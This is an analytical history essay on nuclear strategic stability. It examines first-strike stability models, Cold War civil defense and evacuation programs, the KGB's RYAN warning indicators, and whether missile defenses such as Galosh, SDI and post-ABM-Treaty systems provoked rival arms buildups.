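The office credited its point about equal defenses to Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general at RAND. He and several colleagues built an index to try to measure the temptation to strike first. *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) applied the index to nationwide missile defenses.

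The index uses two losses for each country. The loss from striking first is the damage the country would suffer from retaliation, plus a weighted penalty for whatever damage it failed to do to the enemy. The loss from striking second has the same two parts, but the country absorbs the full first strike and hits back with what is left. Kent and Thaler divide the first loss by the second. If the ratio is close to 1, the country gains little by striking first, and if it is close to 0, the country gains a great deal. They then multiply the two countries' ratios, so a strong temptation on either side lowers the index. This makes sense if each side's fear of the other's temptation is part of the danger.

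Canavan (1997), in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, wrote out a simple version for two equal forces without defenses. Let F be the number of warheads that land in the first strike and S the number that land in the retaliation. L is the weight a country puts on hurting its enemy, and 1/k is roughly the number of valuable targets on each side. Then:

Cost of going first = (1 − e^(−kS) + L·e^(−kF)) / (1 + L)

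Cost of going second = (1 − e^(−kF) + L·e^(−kS)) / (1 + L)

The exponential terms mean that each additional warhead does less damage than the one before, because the first few hit the most valuable targets. Cutting the number from 200 to 20 therefore matters much more than cutting it from 1,000 to 820, although both remove 180 warheads.

Canavan's cost formula can be extended to the example of A and B, assuming 200 valuable targets per side and a weight of 0.3. Without defenses, each country's ratio is 0.57, and the index is 0.33. If only A has interceptors, A's ratio drops to 0.09 and B's to 0.50, and the index falls to about 0.04. If both have interceptors, the index is below 0.01. If both protect their silos instead, the index rises to 0.89. The values depend on the assumptions, but the order of the four cases is what the simple count of warheads would suggest.

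Kent and Thaler found that first-strike stability was robust in 1990, and that a nationwide defense on either side, competing with the other's missiles, would generally erode it. They thought a modest defense might stop accidental launches, unauthorized launches and attacks by smaller nuclear powers without eroding stability. But the planned first phase of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile-defense program President Reagan began in 1983, seemed to exceed that level. They also concluded that any shift from offense to defense would require both sides to keep effective bombers.

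Kent's earlier work with DeValk, *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival* (1986), was somewhat more hopeful. Kent and DeValk described conditions under which the United States could become safe from missile attack without passing through a period when either side would be greatly tempted to strike first. They warned that such a transition would be less likely if the defenses were open to attack, or if both sides kept adding weapons that could destroy hardened targets and did not make their own forces safer.

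### Glaser's objection to good defenses

In "Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad," a 1984 article in *International Security*, the political scientist Charles Glaser set aside doubts about the technology and asked whether the United States would be better off if both superpowers had very effective defenses. His answer depended on both how likely and how destructive war would be. A defense that makes war less destructive can still leave a country less safe if it makes war likely enough.

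Glaser argued that defenses would change little if each side could still annihilate the other. Better defenses would reduce the possible damage, but they would also make the balance sensitive to small changes. A modest improvement in a rival's forces hardly matters when thousands of warheads can survive and reach their targets, but it might give the rival a real advantage when each side can land only a handful. Both sides would then compete hard to gain that advantage or prevent it. Even perfect defenses might not stay perfect, because the other side would have a strong incentive to find a way through. And if leaders stopped fearing nuclear war, they might be more willing to risk a conventional one.

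The case against good defenses is therefore weaker if both sides' defenses are equally good and hard to defeat, if neither side can gain much by striking first, and if conventional war remains unlikely. It also rests on probabilities that nobody can estimate with much confidence. If a defense cut the deaths in a war by nine-tenths, expected deaths would rise only if war became more than ten times as likely. Brennan would presumably have accepted a higher risk of war in return for that reduction in deaths.

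Glaser's point about sensitivity seems sound, though, and the Office of Technology Assessment found something similar. It estimated that a defense would have to let through no more than 1 percent of an attack, and perhaps far less, before the United States could stop relying on retaliation. No one could test such a system against the real Soviet force. The office thought the Soviets could probably prevent the United States from reaching that level of protection if they were determined to.

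### Nitze's three tests

The Reagan administration answered some of these worries with tests that any defense would have to pass. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser, announced them in Philadelphia on February 20, 1985. He said the United States would deploy missile defenses only if they were feasible, survivable and cost-effective at the margin, as Michael Krepon recounts in *Nitze’s Strategic Concept* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010).

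In practice, "feasible" meant effective. An ineffective defense would waste a great deal of money and might still frighten the Soviets.

The State Department's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) explains the other two tests. Survivability mattered for crisis stability because an enemy that could easily destroy parts of the defense, such as its radars or satellites, would have a reason to attack them first in a crisis.

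The requirement that defenses be cost-effective at the margin was meant to discourage an arms race. An additional unit of defense had to cost less than the additional missiles needed to defeat it, or the Soviets could just build more missiles. Kent had studied this question for the Pentagon in the 1960s. According to his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, he concluded that the Soviets could overwhelm any American investment in limiting damage with a larger attack that cost less.

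The marginal cost depends partly on how the rival bases its weapons. In the example, A's 180 interceptors reduce B's retaliation from 200 warheads to 20. To get back to 200, B would need 900 more warheads if it kept them in silos, because A's first strike would destroy four-fifths of them. It would need only 180 more if it put them on submarines that A couldn't find. A defense might therefore look cost-effective against missiles in silos but not against missiles on submarines.

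The tests also had a political purpose. Krepon argues that Nitze and Secretary of State George Shultz wanted deep cuts in nuclear weapons, and that the ambitious defenses favored by their opponents in the administration could not pass the tests. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, called the maneuver "the greatest sting operation in history." The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech quotes a private memo in which Shultz's deputy, Kenneth Dam, wrote that SDI and deep reductions were both "articles of faith with the President." Dam added that the officials responsible for reconciling them could not confront the question.

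The tests have a large gap as a guide to first-strike stability. A's interceptors could be effective, hard to destroy and cheap, and still reduce the retaliation A would face after striking first from 200 warheads to 20. The better one side's defense did on the tests, the more its rival would have to fear. The State Department answered that both sides should negotiate and then add defenses in phases, although it refused to give the Soviets a veto. That would address a one-sided advantage, but two sides with equal defenses could still enter the dangerous middle stage.

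### What the models leave out

Most of these calculations assume two rivals. *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World* (Peters, 2026), a Heritage Foundation paper, argues that mutual vulnerability does not apply among three equals, because any two together could gain first-strike superiority over the third. The worry is reasonable. In the example, if B and a third country C attacked A in turn, and each attack destroyed 80 percent of A's remaining warheads, A would have 40 left to deter both. Peters recommends more offensive weapons and missile defenses, but submarines or better-protected silos would also restore A's ability to retaliate, without shielding its cities.

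The models also cover only the temptation to strike. A country with a good defense may push harder in a dispute even if it never wants to strike. *The Delicate Balance of Survivability* (Bahney and Soper, 2021) uses game theory to argue that missile defenses, combined with weapons that can destroy an enemy's forces, let a state engage in brinkmanship more confidently.

Canavan acknowledged that the result depends heavily on the analyst's choices. A precise account of costs would need details of leaders' preferences that are "not known or knowable," he wrote. The damage a country suffers and the damage it inflicts fall on different people, so there is no firm basis for adding them together. He also noted that some analysts, including some Russians, looked only at the cost of going second, and that this measure gave very different results from the ones Americans generally used.

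Uncertainty about the weapons may matter even more. If A's first strike destroyed 70 percent of B's warheads instead of 80, B would have 300 left, and 120 would get through instead of 20. A modest error in predicting the results of an attack no one has ever tried would multiply the damage by six. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that experts disagreed about the effect of such doubts. Some thought they would make an attacker more cautious. Others thought defenses would weaken deterrence by giving an attacker some chance of escaping retaliation, when without them it had none.

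The office also recorded a strong objection to the idea of an exploitable advantage. Unless its defense was perfect, the attacker could not rule out some warheads reaching its territory, and the prospect of even a few might deter it. Bundy's remark about one bomb on one city supports this objection. If leaders think like this, 20 warheads deter almost as well as 200, and the temptation to strike first in the example largely disappears.

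This argument is persuasive for a leader in ordinary times, who can have peace by doing nothing, but less so for one who believes that an attack is already coming. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, argued that leaders might strike first out of desperation and fatalism rather than because they calculated that they would gain. Such a leader would compare the 20 warheads expected after striking first with the 820 expected after waiting, rather than with peace.

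## Did shelters and evacuation plans alarm the other side?

A cautious planner could use calculations like these to justify alarm over almost any defense. Shelters and evacuation plans, which the ABM Treaty did not restrict, help show how often governments were actually alarmed, because each superpower's intelligence services watched the other's preparations. Much of what people cite as alarm is either an analyst predicting that the other side would be frightened or an advocate using the other side's program to win money for one at home.

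### Kennedy's shelters and the Berlin crisis

In the summer of 1961, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev threatened to sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany, which might have ended American access to West Berlin. President Kennedy responded on July 25 in an address to some 50 million Americans. According to American Heritage magazine, he warned that the United States would meet force with greater force and asked Congress for $93 million to shelter the population from radioactive fallout. In a September letter in Life magazine, *How You Can Survive Fallout*, Kennedy (1961) told readers that the government was surveying public buildings and marking those that could shelter at least 50 people. According to *Nuclear Fallout Shelters Were Never Going to Work*, the plan was to find room for 50 million people.

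Of all the shelter programs, Kennedy's should have looked the most like preparation for war, because he announced it during a confrontation and alongside a military buildup. Opponents at home said it made the danger worse. Kennedy had offered "Neither Red nor dead" as a guide to American policy, and one critic replied that civil defense was the one program that could leave the country both Red and dead.

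Soviet actions that summer are harder to connect with shelters. The CIA's *Berlin Crisis Chronology* (1961) shows that Khrushchev stopped cutting his armed forces and raised defense spending on July 8, more than two weeks before Kennedy's speech. On August 31 he announced that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear tests. In the Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), American intelligence agencies attributed these moves to Western military preparations and to a diplomatic stance that gave Moscow little hope of concessions. Shelters may have added to the impression of Western military preparation, but Khrushchev had started responding before Kennedy asked for them, and the military buildup could explain what he did afterward.

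Influence is easier to trace in the opposite direction, from Soviet actions to American shelters. American Heritage's *The fallout-shelter craze of 1961* says Khrushchev's announcement about testing turned American anxiety into "outright hysteria." Promoters of home shelters, frustrated for years, then launched a furious sales campaign.

Washington also wanted Moscow to notice its preparations. The CIA's *Soviet and Other Reactions to Possible US Courses of Action* (July 11, 1961) tried to predict how the Soviets would react to military, political, economic and clandestine measures over Berlin. These measures were meant to show that the United States would go as far as general war if necessary. Some American officials would probably have been pleased if the shelter program did worry Khrushchev a little.

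Published Soviet comment was scornful. In *United States Civil Defense* (1964), the Soviet general Tolstikov wrote that the Cuban missile crisis had shown the "complete inability" of American civil defense to do its job, and that the fear of nuclear war had turned "like a boomerang" against the people who spread it. This is weak evidence of what the leadership thought, because a general writing for publication would hardly have admitted to being worried. But the program had given Moscow little to worry about by then. The Heritage Foundation reports that Congress refused to fund most of it, officials marked or stocked only half of the planned shelter spaces, and spending fell by 60 percent after the Cuban crisis.

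The Soviet Union may have responded to Kennedy's shelter program by copying it. Khrushchev had closed the Soviet civil defense program at the end of 1959, and Leon Gouré, an American specialist on Soviet civil defense, thought that it grew especially from 1961. The timing is consistent with imitation, but the Berlin crisis alone could have led the Soviets to revive their program.

### The dispute over Soviet civil defense

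By the late 1960s the Soviet program was far larger than the American one. The CIA's *Civil Defense in the Soviet Union* (1969) found that no other country had taught its people so much about the effects of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Schoolchildren had to study civil defense, and workers had to train in it. The CIA thought that Soviet leaders believed a strong program would help the country survive a nuclear war, but that they also used it to instill patriotism and discipline at a time when they feared liberal influences. The CIA's *Comparison of US and USSR Civil Defense Programs* (1969) noted that American programs focused on building shelters, while the Soviet program relied on training and the mass evacuation of cities.

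In the mid-1970s, as Soviet missiles became more accurate, several prominent Americans began to describe Soviet civil defense as part of a plan to fight and survive a nuclear war. Paul Nitze, who later announced the Reagan administration's three tests for missile defenses, argued in Foreign Affairs in 1976 that Soviet civil defense weakened deterrence because it left fewer Soviet citizens exposed to retaliation. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, wrote in Commentary in 1977 that the Soviet Union thought it could fight and win a nuclear war, and cited civil defense as part of his evidence. T. K. Jones, an analyst at Boeing who later joined Reagan's Pentagon, supplied casualty estimates.

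Weinstein (1983), in *The Strategic Implications of Civil Defense*, a study for the Army War College, laid out the reasoning behind American alarm before criticizing it. On this reasoning, the Soviets would evacuate their cities and then destroy most American land-based missiles. Retaliation by the remaining American forces might kill only the low "tens of millions," whereas in one projection an all-out Soviet attack killed 88 percent of Americans. Evacuation could thus tempt Soviet leaders to strike first in a crisis, much as interceptors tempted country A. Soviet leaders might also get their way without fighting, since an American president could hardly risk New York to save Oslo or Bonn, and European allies would know it.

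In *Soviet Civil Defense*, published in July 1978, the CIA estimated that the Soviets probably had enough blast shelters for virtually all their leaders at every level, about 110,000 people. Shelters at key economic sites could hold 12 to 24 percent of the total work force, and blast-resistant shelters in cities could hold at least 10 to 20 percent of the urban population. Everyone else would depend on evacuation, which would take two or three days for most cities and up to a week for the largest. The CIA concluded that nothing the Soviets were doing could prevent massive damage to industry. The Office of Technology Assessment summarized the CIA's assessment the next year in *The Effects of Nuclear War*, available from Atomic Archive.

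Estimates of Soviet losses in a large American attack varied enormously. The study compared the CIA's figures with those of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which was part of the U.S. government, and with Jones's figures for Boeing:

| Estimate | Assumption | Soviet losses |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Worst case | Well over 100 million killed or injured |
| CIA | A week to prepare | Low tens of millions killed or injured |
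| ACDA | Evacuation | 25 to 35 million killed |
| ACDA | Evacuation, and the United States aims reserve weapons at evacuees, exploding them at ground level | 70 to 85 million killed |
| Boeing | City dwellers walk for a day and dig no shelters | 27 percent of the population killed (about 70 million) |
| Boeing | Full evacuation with hastily built shelters | 2 percent killed (about 5 million) |

Estimates of deaths after a successful evacuation range from about 5 million to 85 million, depending mostly on whether the evacuees could protect themselves from fallout and whether the Americans would target them. Jones's lowest figure holds only if the evacuees have time to dig, the ground is neither frozen nor muddy, and the Americans do not target them.

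Skeptics doubted that Soviet leaders would risk their country on such a figure. Weinstein pointed out that the Soviets had never practiced evacuating a whole major city. They had few paved roads and mostly single-track railways, and their plans required some 17 million people to walk 30 miles, then build shelters. The existing urban shelters gave each person 0.5 to 1 square meter, and their ventilation might fail even if the walls held. Jones himself conceded that these shelters "could not help much" against an attack designed to kill the population.

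A Soviet evacuation would also have strengthened American retaliation. American officials would have seen people leaving the cities and put their forces on alert, so more bombers and submarines would have survived a Soviet first strike. The Soviets would therefore have found it very hard to protect their people and still surprise the Americans.

In its February 1977 *Public Interest Report*, the Federation of American Scientists asked why a government that planned to start and survive a nuclear war would have agreed in 1972 not to build missile defenses around its cities. It also offered more ordinary explanations for the Soviet program. Some Western European countries spent about as much per person on civil defense, and evacuation might have worked fairly well in a small nuclear war with China. The federation accused Gouré of quoting selectively. To show that the Soviets planned to survive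 a war, he had quoted the Soviet spokesman Georgy Arbatov as saying that no country could aim to defeat its enemy "at the cost of its own destruction." In an earlier book, he had quoted Arbatov as saying that nuclear war would be suicidal for both countries.

The skeptics had the better case on what Soviet civil defense could do. Their case was weaker on what Soviet leaders thought it could do because, as the Office of Technology Assessment admitted, nobody in the West knew how those leaders rated it. Soviet officials publicly denied that the program mattered to the strategic balance, but this did not settle the question, because, as *The Soviet Civil Defense Shelter Program*, an American study that expressed alarm about the program, noted, they also said they were constantly improving it.

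Some of the American concern was genuine, since officials took the subject seriously in secret as well as in speeches. The intelligence agencies produced a classified *Interagency Intelligence Memorandum on Russian civil defense for nuclear war* (1976), and the National Security Council had already commissioned a study comparing the protection of the American and Soviet populations. But the officials closest to the evidence were often the least alarmed. While the agencies were drafting a public study, probably the one released in 1978, some of their representatives wanted to remove the shelter statistics. According to a CIA memo, they thought people could misuse the numbers, which added little to public understanding. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation argued for a larger American program by quoting the published study's estimate of casualties in the low tens of millions, but left out its worst-case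 estimate of well over 100 million.

### Crisis relocation

The American government's clearest response to Soviet civil defense was to imitate it. On September 29, 1978, President Carter issued Presidential Directive 41, which committed the country to planning for crisis relocation, the evacuation of people from likely targets when war seemed near. The program was to cost about $2 billion over seven years, and in 1982 Reagan proposed spending $4.2 billion. According to the Heritage Foundation, Reagan's plan called for $355 million in 1985, but Congress provided $190 million, about 80 cents per American.

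A few years earlier, the Pentagon had said it wanted to be able to evacuate American cities both to save lives if an attack on them appeared imminent and to "respond in kind" if the Soviets tried to intimidate the United States by emptying their own. Its planners thus thought a government might evacuate its cities to win a dispute.

Evacuating cities in a crisis reveals more about a government's expectations than building shelters in peacetime. Shelters last for decades, so a country may build them without expecting war soon. An evacuation stops much of the economy and can last only a few weeks, so it makes little sense unless leaders think war is close. It also changes the strategic balance at once, and a rival has two or three days to decide what to do while the cities empty. In a chapter reproduced by Atomic Archive, the Office of Technology Assessment thought that Americans could interpret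 the stocking of Soviet shelters as a precaution, because such work was "more ambiguous than an evacuation." Soviet leaders planning a first strike might even decide against evacuating, for fear of provoking an American attack.

The physicists Arthur Broyles and Eugene Wigner supported civil defense, but they accepted much of this in *Civil defense in limited war* (Broyles, Wigner and Drell, 1976), a debate with fellow physicist Sidney Drell. They observed that missiles arrive in far less time than it takes to empty a city, so evacuation offers no protection against a surprise attack. It mainly helps a country that knows when war will start. A government could evacuate first and then provoke a showdown, which would make evacuation "an aggressive move." They contrasted the Soviet plans with China's blast shelters, which people could enter quickly, and inferred that the Chinese feared a sudden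 attack while the Russians expected to choose when war would start.

Broyles and Wigner nonetheless wanted the United States to prepare a "counterevacuation." They cited the National Security Council's study, in which a Soviet attack aimed largely at civilians would kill 45 percent of Americans. Preparations costing about $500 million would reduce this to 11 percent, and shelters costing $35 billion to 5.5 percent. Broyles and Wigner themselves calculated that the Soviets would lose less than 5 percent of their population if they evacuated. They thought this difference would force an American president to give way in a crisis.

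Drell supported the existing program of marking and stocking shelters as insurance against accidental launches, reactor accidents and hurricanes. He objected to plans to move millions of people, especially since the Pentagon was also seeking missiles accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos. An opponent could see developing and rehearsing such plans as preparation for a first strike. The plans would also be hard to keep quiet. Drell expected people to panic in an evacuation they had not rehearsed, and he doubted that a government could persuade them to rehearse without frightening them about the Soviet Union. He thought the shelter campaign of 1961 and 1962 had shown this.

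Broyles and Wigner agreed that an opponent could interpret evacuation plans this way, but asked why the Soviet plans did not alarm Drell. Drell answered that he knew of no evidence that the Soviets had ever rehearsed a mass evacuation, and that the many emigrants from the Soviet Union would surely have mentioned it. He added that Soviet manuals had copied blast distances from American sources and changed miles to kilometers without converting the numbers.

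The two sides therefore agreed that preparing to evacuate could be provocative, and disagreed about whether the Soviets were really prepared and whether the United States should do the same. Drell had the stronger evidence on Soviet readiness. But his argument implies that an untested plan should not frighten anyone much, and the American plan, with its small budget, was not obviously more ready than the Soviet one. Weinstein added a practical point in its favor. Many Americans would leave the cities in a crisis whatever the government did, so some planning would at least reduce the chaos. (A panicked flight might look to Moscow much like an organized one.)

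Moscow's public comments on the American program were dismissive. On November 16, 1978, three days after The New York Times reported Carter's decision, Radio Moscow told English-speaking listeners that the only real safety for Americans lay in friendship with the Soviet Union, "not bomb shelters." Two weeks earlier, it had told Chinese listeners that their tunnels could never protect them from nuclear bombs. Meanwhile, a Soviet civil defense magazine was assuring its readers that no weapon could exist "from which there is no defense." Soviet media said what suited each audience, so these comments are weak evidence of what Soviet leaders feared. Still, the November 16 broadcast mocked American evacuation plans when it could easily have presented them as proof of aggressive intent.

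### Blood drives and shelter filters

The best evidence that a government treated civil defense as a sign of attack comes from Soviet intelligence. In May 1981 the KGB began a worldwide effort to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack, known as RYAN from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack." *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes RYAN using the files of the Stasi, the East German security ministry, which joined the effort. By 1986 the catalogue of warning signs had 292 entries in five categories, one of which was civil defense.

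The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) told officers to look for mass blood drives, particularly in suburbs and rural areas, and for radio and television publicity about giving blood. Other signs included Americans or Europeans clearing unneeded items out of shelters, testing the air filters, vaccinating factory workers or sending hospital patients home early. The closing of large museums also counted, even if the stated reason was repairs. The document gave street addresses for offices of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which ran American civil defense. Earlier instructions, described in CrimeReads' *Oleg Gordievsky, the Greatest Spy You've Never Heard Of*, had also told officers to recruit agents inside civil defense organizations.

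Nearly all these entries describe a change. The KGB had little interest in a shelter that had stood for twenty years, but it was interested in people emptying the shelter and checking its ventilation. Similarly, the emergency agency's existence was public knowledge, and the catalogue listed "significant changes" in what it did and a shift to working "under war mode." Drell and the Office of Technology Assessment drew roughly the same distinction between standing shelters and preparations in a crisis.

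American intelligence agencies took a similar view in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–61* (1961). They expected that Soviet preparations for defense and recovery might give them early warning of an attack. But they warned that analysts would have to weigh such signs against other Soviet activity and the political situation, since the Soviets might only be preparing to defend themselves.

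It is less clear how heavily the KGB weighted blood drives. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, finds no sign that the KGB or the Stasi ranked the indicators or gave them numerical values, and nobody seems to have decided how many it would take to predict an attack. Both services mainly wanted agents who could report a Western decision for war. They had no such agents, so they relied on signs that anyone could see and count. Some of these signs, such as slaughtering livestock and storing the meat, seem to have been based on how the Warsaw Pact itself would have prepared for war.

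Officers in the field did not always take the work seriously. The Nuclear Museum notes that the KGB had its London officers track the price of donated blood, although British donors were not paid. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that officers had to report alarming information even when they doubted it. Headquarters was then alarmed by the reports and asked for more. If he was right, officers could have reported a routine appeal for blood donors as a warning sign whether or not anyone in London believed it meant war. Senior officials saw some of the danger. In August 1984, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence told Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, about "the problem of not getting deceived" by the indicators.

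Soviet leaders were anxious, though perhaps less so than the RYAN program suggests. Yuri Andropov, who launched RYAN as head of the KGB and later led the country, told the head of the Stasi in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war." He thought Washington wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate without fighting, but added that he might be wrong. In 1984 Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were only making propaganda. The National Security Archive concludes from the documents that they were doing both.

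The records do not show that American civil defense caused Soviet leaders' anxiety. In 1983 Andropov was most concerned about the Pershing II missiles that the United States was about to place in West Germany, which could reach Soviet command posts within minutes. That November, NATO officers rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, which some historians think badly frightened Moscow. Nate Jones of the National Security Archive has compared the exercise with the RYAN catalogue. The matches he lists are military, including troop flights, protective suits and new message formats. He had no RYAN report from that month, so his comparison does not show whether anyone in Moscow was also counting blood donors.

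## Did missile defenses make rivals build more weapons?

McNamara predicted that a rival would add offensive weapons to cancel out a defense. Missile defense is a better test of this prediction than shelters are, because intelligence services could only guess what the other side feared but could count its missiles.

The test is hard to apply. A missile can take ten years to deploy after the decision to build it, so a weapon that appears after a defense may have been planned before it. Governments also tend to have several reasons for building a new weapon, and in public they may give only the one that sounds best.

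### Moscow's interceptors

The Soviet Union began building its defense of Moscow in the early 1960s, and in November 1964 it paraded the interceptor, which NATO called Galosh, through Red Square. Soviet crews were also building launch sites near Tallinn, in Estonia, and some American analysts feared these were the start of a nationwide missile defense. The Tallinn sites turned out to hold anti-aircraft missiles, and the Moscow system stopped at 64 launchers.

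In the mid-1960s the United States decided to build missiles that could each send several warheads to separate targets. Putting three warheads on every missile forces the defender to buy roughly three times as many interceptors, so multiple warheads are a cheap way to defeat a defense. Minuteman III, with three warheads, entered service in 1970, and the submarine missile Poseidon, with about ten, followed in 1971. In *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014), Michael Krepon counts these years among the periods when action and reaction were most pronounced.

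The United States had reasons besides Moscow's interceptors to build the new missiles. The political scientist Ted Greenwood, in his 1975 history *Making the MIRV*, found that multiple warheads suited nearly everyone involved. The Air Force wanted to hit more targets, and McNamara could give it more warheads while refusing its requests for more missiles. The United States also kept installing multiple warheads after the ABM Treaty ruled out a nationwide Soviet defense in 1972, and by 1975 it had 550 Minuteman IIIs. Officials could call this insurance against Soviet cheating. Still, the United States would probably have adopted multiple warheads eventually without Galosh, though the Soviet defense may have led it to do so sooner and in larger numbers.

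Britain's response is easier to trace to Moscow's interceptors. The Royal Navy could count on having only one Polaris submarine at sea, with 16 missiles carrying three warheads each. Those 48 warheads faced 64 interceptors, and the treaty would have let the Soviets build up to 100. British governments believed they had to be able to destroy Moscow to deter the Soviet Union. In the 1970s they secretly rebuilt the front end of the missile, at a cost of about £1 billion, and told Parliament only in 1980. The new version, Chevaline, entered service in 1982. It carried decoys and two hardened warheads in place of the original three warheads, so Britain responded to the defense with fewer warheads per missile.

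As in the example of countries A and B, how much the interceptors mattered depended on the size of the retaliatory force. Sixty-four of them made little difference against thousands of American warheads, but they might have stopped most of what a single British submarine could fire.

### The Soviet buildup after the treaty

The Soviet arsenal kept growing after the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defenses, which suggests that American defenses were not driving the buildup. American officials credited the Soviet Union with about 2,500 strategic warheads in 1972. By 1990, it had more than 10,000 under the counting rules of the START treaty. The United States had no missile defense for most of that time, having closed its only site in 1976.

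This is the best evidence for a dissenting account of the arms race published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia. In *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) accept that each superpower paid attention to the other's weapons but deny that American programs led the race. They found no evidence that American restraint brought restraint in return. Many of the former officials they interviewed cited Harold Brown, President Carter's secretary of defense, who told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

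Trachtenberg and colleagues also cite a 1995 study for the Pentagon, which concluded that the Soviets responded to American advances in technology, but that the number of weapons they built depended mainly on their defense industry's need for steady production. They cite Richard Foster of the Stanford Research Institute, who observed in 1965 that some new programs provoked no reaction from the other side and that others provoked imitation rather than a counter. The Soviet buildup of the 1970s looks partly like imitation, since the Soviets began putting multiple warheads on their missiles a few years after the Americans did. The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons allowed this because it capped missile launchers but not warheads.

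The Soviet record shows that limiting defenses was not enough to stop the growth of offensive forces, contrary to the hopes in the treaty's preamble. That doesn't mean defenses have no effect, because a buildup can have several causes, and removing one may slow it without ending it. Nobody knows how many warheads the Soviets would have built if the United States had put interceptors around 25 or 50 cities. Brown's remark is also about military spending in general, not defenses in particular.

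Some of the institute's evidence should be discounted a little, because Payne is the strategic-defense advocate whom the Office of Technology Assessment quoted in the 1980s, and many of the officials interviewed had worked on the policies that critics called provocative. But a more neutral source, an official Pentagon history completed in 1981, reached a similar conclusion, finding "complex patterns of mutual influence" and no cycle simple enough to generalize about.

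### Planning against Star Wars

The United States never deployed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), so any Soviet response was to a research program and to Reagan's March 1983 speech announcing it.

The most useful evidence comes from the papers of Vitaly Kataev, who worked on defense industry for the Communist Party's Central Committee. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, used them to reconstruct what the Soviets did. In 1985 the leadership approved a large package of research on missile defense and space weapons. Design bureaus already wanted to pursue much of this work, and SDI gave them a reason to ask for money. One result was a test model of an orbiting laser station, which failed to reach orbit when the Soviets launched it in May 1987. Work on the laser had begun in the 1970s. To some extent, then, the Soviets responded to an American defense program by working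 on defenses of their own, as Brennan had thought they might.

Soviet scientists also recommended cheaper measures, such as decoys and missiles whose engines burned out faster, leaving space weapons less time to hit the missiles. One design bureau started work on a glider that would separate from its missile and maneuver toward the target. By the later 1980s, according to Podvig, Soviet experts had concluded that such measures could defeat any system the United States was likely to build. He found little sign of a spending surge large enough to bankrupt the country, though some admirers of SDI have claimed there was one. Njolstad (1994), in *In Search of Superiority*, a Norwegian study written before most of the archives opened, gave the American buildup more credit, though he thought its effect was hard to estimate. He thought it had probably helped to speed the Soviet collapse.

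SDI's clearest military effect may have been to delay cuts in nuclear weapons. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev nearly agreed to eliminate ballistic missiles or even all nuclear weapons. The deal failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI to the laboratory and Reagan refused. Neither government was certain to carry out so drastic an agreement. The two governments signed START, which made smaller cuts, in 1991, when SDI had shrunk and the ABM Treaty was still in force.

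### After the ABM Treaty

The United States left the treaty to defend itself against small states. In July 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld warned that North Korea or Iran could build a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to do so. Weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. When President George W. Bush announced the withdrawal in December 2001, he said the treaty kept the country from protecting itself against terrorists and "rogue" states. The system he built was still small at the end of 2017, with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California.

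President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Russian forces shrank for years afterward. In May 2002 the two countries agreed to cut their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each, and the New START treaty of 2010 lowered the limit to 1,550. Russia declared 1,444 deployed strategic warheads in February 2018.

Yet one Russian response followed almost at once. The START II treaty of 1993, which never took effect, would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The Russian parliament ratified it in 2000 but reserved the right to abandon it if the United States left the ABM Treaty. In June 2002, a day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II. Because Russia had stated this condition in advance, the sequence is some evidence of an American-led arms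 race, though John Harvey, an Obama-era Pentagon official, told Trachtenberg and colleagues that there was "not one piece of evidence" for one. Russia also had a financial motive to keep multiple warheads, since putting several on one missile costs less than building several missiles.

In March 2018, Putin presented a heavy missile called Sarmat, a hypersonic glider called Avangard, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone. He described them as a response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Lamb and Grego (2026) accept his account in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*. Most of the weapons are clearly meant to get past interceptors. Avangard can maneuver on its way to the target, and the drone avoids missile defenses by traveling underwater.

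The timing fits Putin's account less well. Avangard descends from a Soviet glider project of the 1980s, so if it began as a response to any American defense, that defense was SDI. Sarmat replaces a Soviet missile that was nearing the end of its life and whose manufacturer was in Ukraine, so Russia would have needed something like it anyway. Putin also gave this account 17 days before an election. Missile defense probably influenced what kinds of weapons Russia developed and helped their designers keep their funding, but it did not increase the number of deployed warheads.

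### Assuming the worst

McNamara described the action-reaction cycle in 1967, but he had been contributing to it five years earlier. In a December 1962 conversation with President Kennedy, which Arms Control Wonk reproduces, he recommended working out how many strategic weapons the United States needed and then buying "twice what any reasonable person would say is required," because the country could not risk having too few.

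A planner who thinks this way will respond to a defense before it works, and sometimes to one that doesn't exist, as American planners did with the Tallinn sites. The new American missiles would take years to build, so planners had to consider what the Soviets might have by then, possibly a nationwide missile defense. McNamara allowed for this in his 1967 speech when he said that even "realistically potential actions" were enough to cause a reaction.

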